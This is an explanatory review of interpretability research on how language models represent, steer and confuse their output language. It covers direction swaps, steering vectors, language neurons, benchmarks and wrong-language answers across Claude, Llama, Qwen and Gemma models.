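A related test avoids the problem of position. To continue text with lines of even width, a model must track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every position, including those in the passage. When asked for the width of one passage's lines, the model then answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the number's first letter, it answered S instead of F. But when it continued the passage, it broke its lines in the same place as before. Results were similar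 across 11 passages. However, numbers were almost absent from the lens during continuation, so there was little to swap. This is good evidence that the model can use line width without the width's label, but language may work differently, since a language's label is present throughout.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except the directions for words the model was about to write. On text resembling the training data, most next-token predictions stayed the same, while the heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to near zero. Translation also fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These results would make sense if a model needs the language's name when an instruction sets the output language, but not when the preceding text does. Translation could also have suffered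 for other reasons, such as the model losing track of the meaning. The test on ordinary text was not specific to Spanish, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep writing Spanish without the "Spanish" direction.

The most direct evidence for separate representations comes from code. The researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. At the code tokens, they measured the strength of the "python" direction and the response of a probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the J-lens part. They ran similar tests on verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically strengthened the direction for the named property by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Examples that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. A real past-tense sentence moved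 the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list.

The label and the property can therefore vary separately at the same tokens. But the researchers did not edit the activations along the probe's direction, so these results don't show that the model uses that information to continue the text.

Three transcoder features suggest how a model could write French without using the language's name. The researchers applied the lens to what each feature reads and writes. One reads the concept of water together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and writes the beginning of "eau", the French for "water". The other two do the same for "love" and "game". If the model relies largely on features like these to write French, exchanging the names "French" and "Spanish" would leave the features' input mostly intact. But these are three selected examples,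 and the researchers did not test how removing the features affects the model's French.

Repeating the language swap at every position, including the words the model writes, would settle whether the model uses the same direction from the passage to continue the text as it does to name the language. It would also help to run the opposite experiment, disabling the units a model needs to write Spanish and then asking it to name the language. Chen and colleagues did the first step for French by blocking experts in Qwen3, but they then gave the model mathematics questions instead of asking it to name the language.

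### Labels that appear on request

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether a question affects which labels appear while the model reads. Before the same passage, they asked the model either for the next word or for a property of the text. In an example that called for an adjective, the model supplied one without "adjective" appearing in the lens. But when it was asked for the next word's part of speech, labels related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Similarly, "past" appeared only when the model had to say when the events took place.

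An appendix extends this to dialect, register, tone and grammatical number, with one passage for each. When asked for the next word of a passage in British spelling, the model gave "colour", although the dialect's label appeared at few or no positions in the passage. When the model was asked to name the dialect instead, the label appeared at several positions. The results for register were similar. This fits with the Commonwealth neuron that Gibson found in GPT-2, since a neuron can favour British spellings without making the word "British" more likely.

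The result could partly reflect priming, because a question about parts of speech might activate several grammatical terms. In another of the paper's experiments, mentioning a concept was enough to make it appear in the lens on most trials. Checking whether "noun" and "verb" appear as often as "adjective" would show how much of the effect is priming. The researchers did not swap the dialect or register labels, so the appendix shows when these labels are present but not whether the model uses them.

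A missing label is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the lens has directions only for single tokens. It has none for a language whose name takes several tokens, or for a genre such as "Victorian ghost story". In a review that Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Butlin and his co-authors argue that the lens probably captures only part of what the model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues partly address the single-token limit with a "template lens", which builds a direction for a longer word from the activations just before the model would write it.

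### English directions and a Chinese answer

The paper also revisits the task of finding the antonym of "small", which Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt is in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"), and the lens shows "big" and "bigger" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped these directions for the directions for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). Directions defined by English words can therefore control the meaning of a Chinese answer.

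The researchers take this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English". Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more cautious in his review. He expects the directions for an English word and its translation to overlap considerably, in which case editing "big" would also edit 大. English words might also rank higher in the lens just because their output vectors are longer. He still thinks the paper's evidence as a whole points towards English as the default.

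The word "Chinese" also appears in the lens, and the researchers suggest that it represents the language the answer should be in. But in their Spanish experiment, changing the language's name at the question did not change the language of the continuation, so "Chinese" may be present without controlling the output. Swapping it for "French" in the antonym prompt would test this.

### Tests on open models

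Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, averaging over only 25 texts. They reproduced the multilingual results, both when reading the lens and when swapping directions. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. They don't list the Spanish and French swap among their replications, so their work is stronger evidence for the lens than for the separation between naming a language and writing in it.

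The directions do affect the output of many other models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports adding a word's direction about halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, this made the word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The lens may work less well in very small models. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped.

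Nanda's group also found a possible signal for genre. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including a line about a drummer boy that could be prose or verse. Shortly afterwards, "song" or "poem" appeared. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the genre label appeared earlier and the Chinese phrases were much less common.

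They then steered the model away from these phrases. Normally, Qwen recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one steered example it praised the egg's nutritional value. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, steering made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the phrases were prominent. Removing the phrases' directions, instead of steering against them, had little effect, so the steering may have disrupted the model in some other way. Even if the phrases help Qwen work out what it is reading, the experiment does not show whether Qwen needs the label "poem" to continue a poem.

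## Changing the output language by intervention

When researchers swapped the names "Spanish" and "French" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model named the wrong language but kept writing Spanish. Other interventions change the language a model writes in without any request in the prompt. Most add something typical of the new language to the model's activations, but they differ in where researchers add it and how they choose it.

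### Silencing some neurons and activating others

Gurgurov and colleagues used the neurons they had selected with LAPE in 21 languages to control what Llama 3.1 8B writes. To get a Japanese answer to a German question, they took three steps:

1. Record the average activation of each Japanese neuron on Japanese text.
2. While the model runs, set the German neurons to zero or a small negative value.
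3. Add each Japanese neuron's recorded average to its current activation.

With zero as the silenced value, the new activations are

aᵢ′ = 0, for each German neuron i

aⱼ′ = aⱼ + bⱼ, for each Japanese neuron j

where bⱼ is the recorded average. If a Japanese neuron has an activation of 0.1 on some token of the German question and averages 0.8 on Japanese text, its new value is 0.9. Tang and colleagues had replaced the activation with the average, which would make it 0.8 on every token. Adding preserves the differences between tokens, so it should disturb the model less.

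Gurgurov and colleagues asked six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of the 21 languages and used a classifier to identify the language of the answers. These are the success rates when they used the top 5% of neurons:

| Change to the target-language neurons | Source language left alone | Source language silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
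| Add a difference between two languages' averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Activating the target language accounted for most of the effect, and silencing the source language raised the success rate by another 10 to 14 percentage points. Languages with a lot of training data, such as Chinese and German, were easier to produce. The classifier checked only the language, so a nonsensical answer could count as a success.

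### Adding a difference of averages

A steering vector makes it unnecessary to select neurons. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text in two languages, average the residual stream at one layer for each language, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length one and add a multiple of it while the model writes:

Δ = (mean activation on the target language) − (mean activation on the source language)

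h′ = h + α Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the residual stream at one token, and α is the strength of the push.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with an average of (2, 1) on English text and (5, 5) on German. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 5, an English token at (2.5, 0.5) moves to (5.5, 4.5). Its offset from the German average is now (0.5, −0.5), the same as its original offset from the English average. The move therefore preserves whatever distinguished the token from a typical English one, which helps explain how a steered model can answer the original question in a new language. With α = 10, the token would land at (8.5, 8.5), far beyond the German average, where activations from ordinary text may rarely or never fall.

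### Directions that separate languages

A trained probe also provides a direction. Its weights w define the direction along which it distinguishes German from other languages, so researchers can add αw/‖w‖ to the residual stream. Linear discriminant analysis computes a similar direction from a formula:

v = Σ⁻¹ (mean on the target language − mean on the other languages)

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each language. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among texts in the same language, because these are less reliable for telling languages apart.

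But a direction that separates languages well may be a poor one to add. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the two coordinates vary independently within each language, with variances of 9 and 1. The discriminant direction is then (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.08, 1.00) after scaling. With α = 5, the English token moves to about (2.9, 5.5). Its second coordinate now looks German, but its first has hardly changed. If later layers use both coordinates to choose the language, they receive conflicting evidence.

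Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and researchers have used it for steering in two very different ways. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, applies it to the target language alone. It keeps the 20 main components, the rows of a matrix U, and strengthens whatever part of the current activation lies along them:

u = UᵀUh

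h′ = h + α u/‖u‖

These components describe how German activations differ from one another, so there is little reason to expect them to turn English into German. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) instead fitted components to the activations of both languages together and chose the one on which the languages differed most relative to their spread. He compared this axis with the difference between the languages' average activations in Qwen 3.5-2B, changing the activations by the same amount in each case. The axis succeeded more often from English to Chinese (24.5% against 11.2%) and from Chinese to English (47.5% against 25.2%).

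### Adding to sparse autoencoder features

The difference of averages also works on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers encode the residual stream into a list of feature strengths f, add the difference between two languages' average strengths, and decode the result:

h′ = decode(f + α Δf/‖Δf‖) + ε

The term ε adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to capture. Without it, the model would lose that information even if α were zero. In principle, researchers can see which features they are changing with this method, but the edit depends on the autoencoder having learned suitable features for the language.

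### Comparing the methods

*CLaS-Bench* tests these methods on 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, from French and Japanese to Maltese and Tibetan. One question asks for the basics of quantum computing, and another asks how a medieval knight would introduce himself at a banquet. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English questions. For each target language, the model receives every question in all 32 languages, or 2,240 prompts.

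A classifier measures the share of answers in the target language, L. Another model, Qwen3-8B, grades each answer's relevance from 0 to 2, with instructions to ignore its language. The average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is R. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

combined = 2LR / (L + R)

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B. The table gives average scores in percent:

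| Method | Llama: language | Llama: relevance | Llama: combined | Aya: language | Aya: relevance | Aya: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
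| Probe direction | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 15.0 |
| Autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – | – | – |
| Discriminant direction | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 94.3 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 94.3 | 7.1 |

The difference of averages had the best average score on Llama, but on Aya both kinds of instruction and the LAPE neurons did better. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the method consistently beats every other. Aya is a multilingual model, so it follows requests for a language more reliably, and steering has less room to improve its output.

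Because one in 32 questions is already in the target language, a method that does nothing would score about 3% for language and 6% overall. The principal components scored close to this on Aya, where the model gave relevant answers but nearly always in the language of the question. On Llama, they produced the target language almost half the time, but most of that output was nonsense. The intervention may have been too weak for Aya and too disruptive for Llama, so the low scores don't prove that the directions contain no information about language.

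The settings also affect the ranking. The researchers appear to have chosen each method's layer and strength from results on the same questions, which favours steering over prompting. For the autoencoder, the paper's text calls a strength of 15 best, but its list of settings gives 5, so the method may be able to do better than 42.3. When they asked Llama to answer in English, it did so only 3.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% for Swahili, which is odd enough to suggest a problem with those prompts.

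In Llama, an intervention of strength 1 in early layers was enough to switch the output language, while later layers needed a stronger one. Strong interventions in early layers made the text incoherent, but equally strong ones in later layers did much less damage.

Steering worked worst for languages with little training data. On Llama, the difference of averages had a combined score of 15.6 for Maltese and 49.8 for Swahili, while an English instruction scored 68.7 and 83.8. A model that knows little Maltese may not have a clear enough average for it.

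The benchmark's ranking for Llama also contradicts that of Gurgurov and colleagues, who found that adding to neurons worked better than the difference of averages. They used the base model and shorter questions. Their results for the difference of averages also changed with the share of neurons they selected, so they probably applied it to those neurons rather than to the whole residual stream. If so, the two studies used the same name for different methods.

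### Multilingual autoencoders and the choice of layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (May 2026) examines whether autoencoders steer language poorly because they learn mostly from English. The researchers trained English-only and multilingual autoencoders of the same design for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. They gave each model an English sentence, asked for a translation in one language, and steered the model towards another. For example, the instruction might be in German while the steering vector pushed towards Spanish.

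On Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders did better than the English-only ones on every measure of language and quality, and at summarising English articles in five languages. On Llama, the gains were smaller and mainly in text quality. These comparisons used the best layer for each autoencoder. They suggest that training data partly explains why autoencoders did poorly in *CLaS-Bench*, though that benchmark tested different autoencoders.

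The paper also proposes a way to choose a layer without trying them all. At each layer, the researchers compute one steering vector per language and the correlation between every pair of vectors. They then measure how much the vectors have in common:

f = (largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix) / (sum of all its eigenvalues)

If the vectors all point the same way, f is 1, and if they are uncorrelated, it is 1 divided by the number of languages. The paper defines separability as 1 − f and recommends layers where f and separability are both one half. If all 21 languages in the study were equally correlated with each other, f would be one half at a correlation of 0.475.

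The paper argues that a model needs shared structure to keep the meaning and language-specific structure to change the words, so an intervention should work less well in a layer with too little of either. It reports that intervening in the chosen layers gave a good balance between changing the output language and preserving the quality of the text. But the threshold of one half depends on how the paper defines separability, so only intervention experiments can justify it.

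### Producing text in low-resource languages

Steering can also help when the prompt already asks for the right language. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used it to generate training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. They tested two kinds of vector. The language vector was the average activation on one language minus the average on the others. The quality vector was the average activation on human-written text minus the average on the same text after machine translation into another language and back.

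They added these vectors to four Llama and Gemma models while the models wrote short texts with a given topic or sentiment. They then trained a small classifier on the texts and tested it on human writing. With a simple prompt, language steering raised the classifier's F1 by 1.7 to 3.2 points on average, depending on the model and layer. Quality steering raised it by 2.0 to 4.6 points. The gains were mostly smaller when the prompt included examples in the target language.

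Results for individual languages varied much more. Language steering at layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B raised F1 on Amharic by 10.6 points, but at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B it lowered F1 by 1.9 points. The researchers chose the best of four strengths for each case on validation data, so some of the gain may come from trying several strengths.

The gain also may not come from better Amharic or Maltese. For most languages, the quality and language vectors pointed in strongly opposed directions, yet both improved the classifier. Steering early layers also made the texts more varied, which is useful in training data. Almost any moderate disturbance might have the same effect. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the benefit depends on the direction.

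### Removing a signal and supplying one

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with the neuron studies. They looked for neurons in Qwen3-4B that responded differently to English and Chinese prompts and whose output favoured the words of one language. When they ablated up to 200 of these neurons, the model's answers to English prompts still contained no Chinese.

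They then added a single direction to the residual stream at the last token, at every step of writing:

d = (mean output vector of five common Chinese characters) − (mean output vector of five common English words)

This direction comes from the model's weights, not from its activations on text. Adding it at layer 20 switched the answer to fluent Chinese for 99.1% of 580 English prompts.

The effect depended heavily on the layer at which the researchers added the direction. They asked the model for the capital of France. Adding the direction at the first layer produced gibberish, and adding it at layer 12 made the model give the capital of Belgium, mostly in Chinese. At layers 18 and 19, the model correctly answered "Paris" in Chinese, and from layer 22 on, it answered in English as usual.

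Ablating neurons can fail to change the output language even when adding a direction succeeds, because the two interventions test different things. Suppose a model scores English words 10 points above Chinese words, and the ablated neurons supply 3 of those points. Removing them leaves a lead of 7, so the model still writes English even though those neurons contributed to that choice. With addition, researchers can increase the direction's strength until it outweighs the whole lead.

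Ablation also does nothing to favor Chinese in particular. The model can still attend to the English prompt, and English is often the default anyway. A fairer test would ablate language neurons while the model reads Chinese and check whether it switches to English. Liu and colleagues did this in a related model, Qwen2.5-3B, and again found no effect. But 200 neurons are only about 0.06% of those in Qwen3-4B, while Gurgurov and colleagues changed up to 5%.

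Disabling parts of a model can change its output language if enough is disabled. When Gurgurov and colleagues silenced the neurons of the dominant languages one language after another, the model switched to the next most likely language. Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B stop answering in French by blocking the French experts in its late layers. In most neuron studies that switch the output to a chosen language, researchers also activate that language's neurons, and the feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise activated the new language's features. Their success is consistent with Liu and colleagues' failure to produce Chinese by ablation alone.

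### Why the same direction failed in Gemma

In Gemma-3-4B, adding the direction had no effect at any layer. It worked in only three of the 19 models Liu and colleagues tested, all three from the Qwen family. They conclude that the intervention requires bilingual training and a suitable balance between the model's last feed-forward layer and the residual stream entering that layer. The ratio of their contributions to the choice of language should be between 0.3 and 1.1.

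The paper's figures do not support this rule well. It gives a ratio of 0.20 for language in Qwen3-4B, which is outside the range, but the table supporting the rule lists 0.57, the value given elsewhere for refusing harmful requests. Qwen3.5-2B met both conditions but produced broken text. The paper also describes language as steerable in Llama, although its table lists all the Llama models as failures.

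Srivastav's experiments suggest that Liu and colleagues' failures come more from the method than from the models. He steered three of the models on which they failed, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5-2B and Qwen 3.5-9B, from English to Chinese. He also steered a newer Gemma model, Gemma-4-12B. He computed his directions from activations at the layer he was changing. Output vectors are designed for the end of the model, so a direction built from them may not suit the middle layers of many models.

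The steering strength may also have been too low for Gemma, which would explain why steering had no effect. Cegin and colleagues needed strengths of 25 to 100 for Gemma 2 but only 1 to 4 for Llama, which often collapsed into repetition or empty answers at the higher values. Liu and colleagues' vectors are on a different scale, so the numbers are not directly comparable. To test whether Gemma-3-4B resists steering, researchers could add a difference of averages and set its strength relative to the length of the model's activations.

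### Damage to the rest of the answer

A model can switch language and lose some of its abilities. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions in English and pushed it towards Chinese:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Request for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
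| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, most of the drop in accuracy came from answers in the wrong format. Among valid answers, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering. With strong steering, all the output was in Chinese, but none of it contained a usable answer. This condition would have scored highest on a test that counted only Chinese characters.

Strong pushes late in the network damaged the output most often in Srivastav's experiments. Across 20 combinations of model and direction, the damage typically began about three quarters of the way through the layers, with more repetition and less varied words. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the outputs he tried to steer from Chinese to English were in the right language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese. Steering towards English was easier in every pair that included English,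 but neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish.

Changing the language can also affect unrelated behaviour. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B favours opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure" in response to harmful requests. Adding the Chinese direction at a strength of 30 or less increased this preference, but a strength of 50 cut it by about half. They also used 50 in their layer-by-layer test of language switching. The switch to Chinese became reliable only above about 40, so a strength that controls the language well may also weaken refusals.

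One remedy is to push only when necessary. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, published in October, kept the steering direction d fixed but trained a small function to set its strength at each layer and token:

α(h) = w · h + b

h′ = h + α(h) d

This function can reduce the push if the activations already indicate German. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with a constant push and 68.1% with an adjustable one. These averages combine steering for language with steering for other things, such as formality, so the drop from changing the language alone could be different. Steering language and behaviour together lowered the average to 41.6% with constant strengths, but only to 63.9% with functions trained jointly.

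### Better control without better understanding

Since language neurons can control which language a model writes in, strengthening the neurons for one language might also help the model with tasks in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese while fixing the activations of the test language's neurons at various values.

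Setting the language neurons to their average values on the test language hardly changed Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy went from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Question answering in Chinese got much worse, with exact matches falling from 56% to 10%. Training only the language neurons did not help either, and gave about the same results as training randomly chosen ones.

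Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They improved translation scores by up to 10% by adding to the neurons' activations instead of replacing them, though their results on other tasks ranged from modest gains to no change. Both findings could be right because the methods differ. Replacing a neuron's activation erases anything else it carries, such as information about the question, while adding to it preserves some of that information. Translation also depends directly on writing the target language, which these neurons seem to help with most.

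Mondal and colleagues also question whether setting a neuron to zero silences it, since its usual value may be negative. They compared zero with the neuron's tenth percentile, a value lower than 90% of its activations, and got mixed results for LAPE neurons. On question answering in Vietnamese, Llama's exact matches fell from 41% to 32% with zero and to 10% with the tenth percentile. In Hindi, they fell from 38% to 23% with zero but only to 37% with the tenth percentile. So it is unclear which value best represents a silent neuron, and studies that use different values may not be comparable.

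### Does the model use the direction itself?

A vector that switches the output language may differ from the signal the model normally uses. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the prompts, yet worked about equally well. The same could be true of output language, which Braun did not study. If several directions can make the model write in German, finding one that works doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

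Steering a model with constant strength can give the desired output while putting the model in a state that a normal request would not produce. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues measured activations along the steering direction when they steered a model, when they prompted it for the same result, and when they did neither. On average, activations under constant steering were 12.45 units from those of the prompted model, slightly further than the 11.87 units with neither steering nor prompting. With adjustable strength, the distance fell to 8.06. These averages also include behaviours other than language.

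Srivastav added and removed the same language axis in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding it turned Chinese answers into English across a wide range of layers. Removing it from a single early or middle layer changed little, and the answers stayed about 89% Chinese. Removal had a large effect only at the last layer, where it cut the share of Chinese characters to 18%. The model may not use the axis in the earlier layers, or later layers may restore the signal from the Chinese prompt. Removing the axis at every prompt token, in every layer up to the middle, would make the signal harder to restore. If the answers were still in Chinese, the model would have to be using something else.

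## Wrong-language answers and planted switches

Models sometimes switch to the wrong language without anyone steering them, such as when a user asks a question in Arabic and the model answers in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, named this error language confusion. It can affect a whole answer, a few lines or a single word. The term covers only mistaken switches, unlike the mixing that bilingual people usually do on purpose. Because the same model often gets the language right, researchers can compare its successes with its failures to find out what sets the output language.

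### How often it happens

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in it. The other 4,500 are English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. A classifier checks each line of the answer, and the main score is

line-level pass rate = (answers with every line in the right language) / (all answers)

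Llama 3 70B Instruct passed 46% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and it never answered a Korean prompt entirely in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 99% and 81%, and GPT-4o passed 99% and 92%.

Llama 3 could write these languages. On six of them, including Korean and Arabic, the version without instruction tuning had a pass rate of 95%, while the tuned version had a pass rate of 12%. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the tuning data was mostly English and tested the idea on the base version of Cohere's Command R. Tuning it on English instructions lowered its pass rate from 86% to 78%. When 10% of the data was in other languages, the pass rate rose to 98%. Training can therefore push a model towards English answers even if it still recognises the language of the prompt.

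More recent models make the error less often. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, counted translations that contained characters from the wrong script. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. Newer models have since replaced all three. *TLPO* (2026) proposes a way to train the error out of models, but one of its models passed more than 99% of tests in Chinese before that training.

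According to *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), Qwen3 reasoning models usually reason in English when the prompt is in a language other than English, Chinese or Russian. They sometimes give the final answer in English too, such as "green" when a German question calls for "grün".

### Where a wrong switch begins

Marchisio and colleagues call the first token in the wrong language a confusion point. They found nine confusion points in 15 Chinese answers from Command R. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 1.23 at these points and 0.36 elsewhere, so the switches tended to occur where many continuations were plausible. In such places, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities can easily produce an English one.

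Chance only partly explains wrong-language answers. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the most probable token at a confusion point was in the wrong language 57% of the time, though a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99% of the time.

The lengths of the output vectors may explain some of these errors. A token's score is

score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos(h, e)

where h is the final activation vector and e is the token's output vector. If two tokens' vectors are at the same angle to h and the cosine is positive, the longer one gets the higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts other than these and Latin. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from h which scripts could come next, using the model's own predictions corrected for vector length. Blocking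 the other scripts reduced stray Latin letters in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.4% of answers to 0.4%. But vector length can't explain switches between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

### The last layers before a wrong switch

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B with a version fine-tuned on multilingual conversations, which rarely answers in the wrong language. In each of the original model's failed answers, they replaced the first wrong-language token with the one the multilingual version produced. Across 15 languages, this raised the share of lines in the right language from 40% to 73%. The first wrong token therefore strongly affects the language of the rest of the answer, probably because the model uses the words it has already written as further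 evidence of the language.

Nie and colleagues then applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point and counted the English tokens among the top ten at each layer. They did the same for successful answers. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both cases. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook English only in the successful answers. The two cases had to differ at the final layer, which determines the next token, so their similarity until shortly before it is more informative.

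To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much each neuron raised the log probability of the wrong token w:

importance = log p(w | stream with the neuron's output) − log p(w | stream without it)

The most important neurons were mostly in the last layers, partly because the measure applies the model's output step directly to the stream at the neuron's layer. An early neuron that favours English by influencing later layers could get a low score.

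They selected 100 neurons for each language, about 0.02% of the model's total, and set them to zero. The table shows the average over 14 languages other than English:

| Basis for choosing the 100 neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 35.7% |
| Most often among the important ones | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual training | 77.8% |

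The second row is a control, which shows that removing just any 100 important neurons is not enough. The last method raised Chinese from 24% to 89%, but Korean only from 24% to 40%.

Weakening English was often enough for Nie and colleagues because their prompts already favoured the right language, unlike the English prompts on which Liu and colleagues failed to produce Chinese by ablation.

The edit lowered accuracy in some languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%, but it fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian. It rose in some other languages, including Turkish. Accuracy at judging whether a review is positive hardly changed. Neither test requires the model to write at length, so the results only weakly support the paper's claim that the edit does not harm general competence.

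### Right answer, wrong language

An answer in the wrong language can still be correct. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, put a Hindi sentence before 500 English trivia questions. The sentence told the model to ignore it, but Llama 3.1 8B still used Devanagari letters in 58% of its answers. Of these answers, 148 were to questions the model had got right without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of those were still correct. Four other small models used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of answers. Some of the switched answers were just names such as "Colombia" in Devanagari letters, so the experiment can't fully separate a change of language from a change of script.

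Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for the layers in which language and content become separate. They used sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time and only while the model was producing its first token.

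The copied activations could contain the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer compared four interventions:

- Copy the activations from the same sentence.
- Copy them from a different sentence translated in the successful direction.
- Copy the average over all the successful runs.
- Add the difference between the averages of the successful and failing runs.

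Only the first can supply the content of the particular sentence. If the others work equally well, the improvement must come from something the successful runs share, such as the output language.

They first examined pairs in which the successful translation was into English and the failed one into another language. In Gemma, copying activations before layer 15 had almost no effect. At layer 16, all four interventions switched many outputs to English, with similar results. The model could still translate the right sentence after receiving activations from another one, because the original sentence remained in the prompt. The activations at layer 16 therefore carry a signal for English that does not depend on the sentence.

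To isolate content, the researchers used pairs with the same target language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English. Copying layer 17 activations from the same sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while copying them from a different sentence made it 2.4 points worse. These changes are small. The effect was much clearer in a reading test, which used four-option questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying activations from the correctly answered version gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question gave about 26%, close to chance.

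The order was the same in three models. The table shows the layer at which copying began to have each effect:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Transfer of content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Switch between related target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English developed gradually over layers 10 to 13, so its separation from content is less clear.

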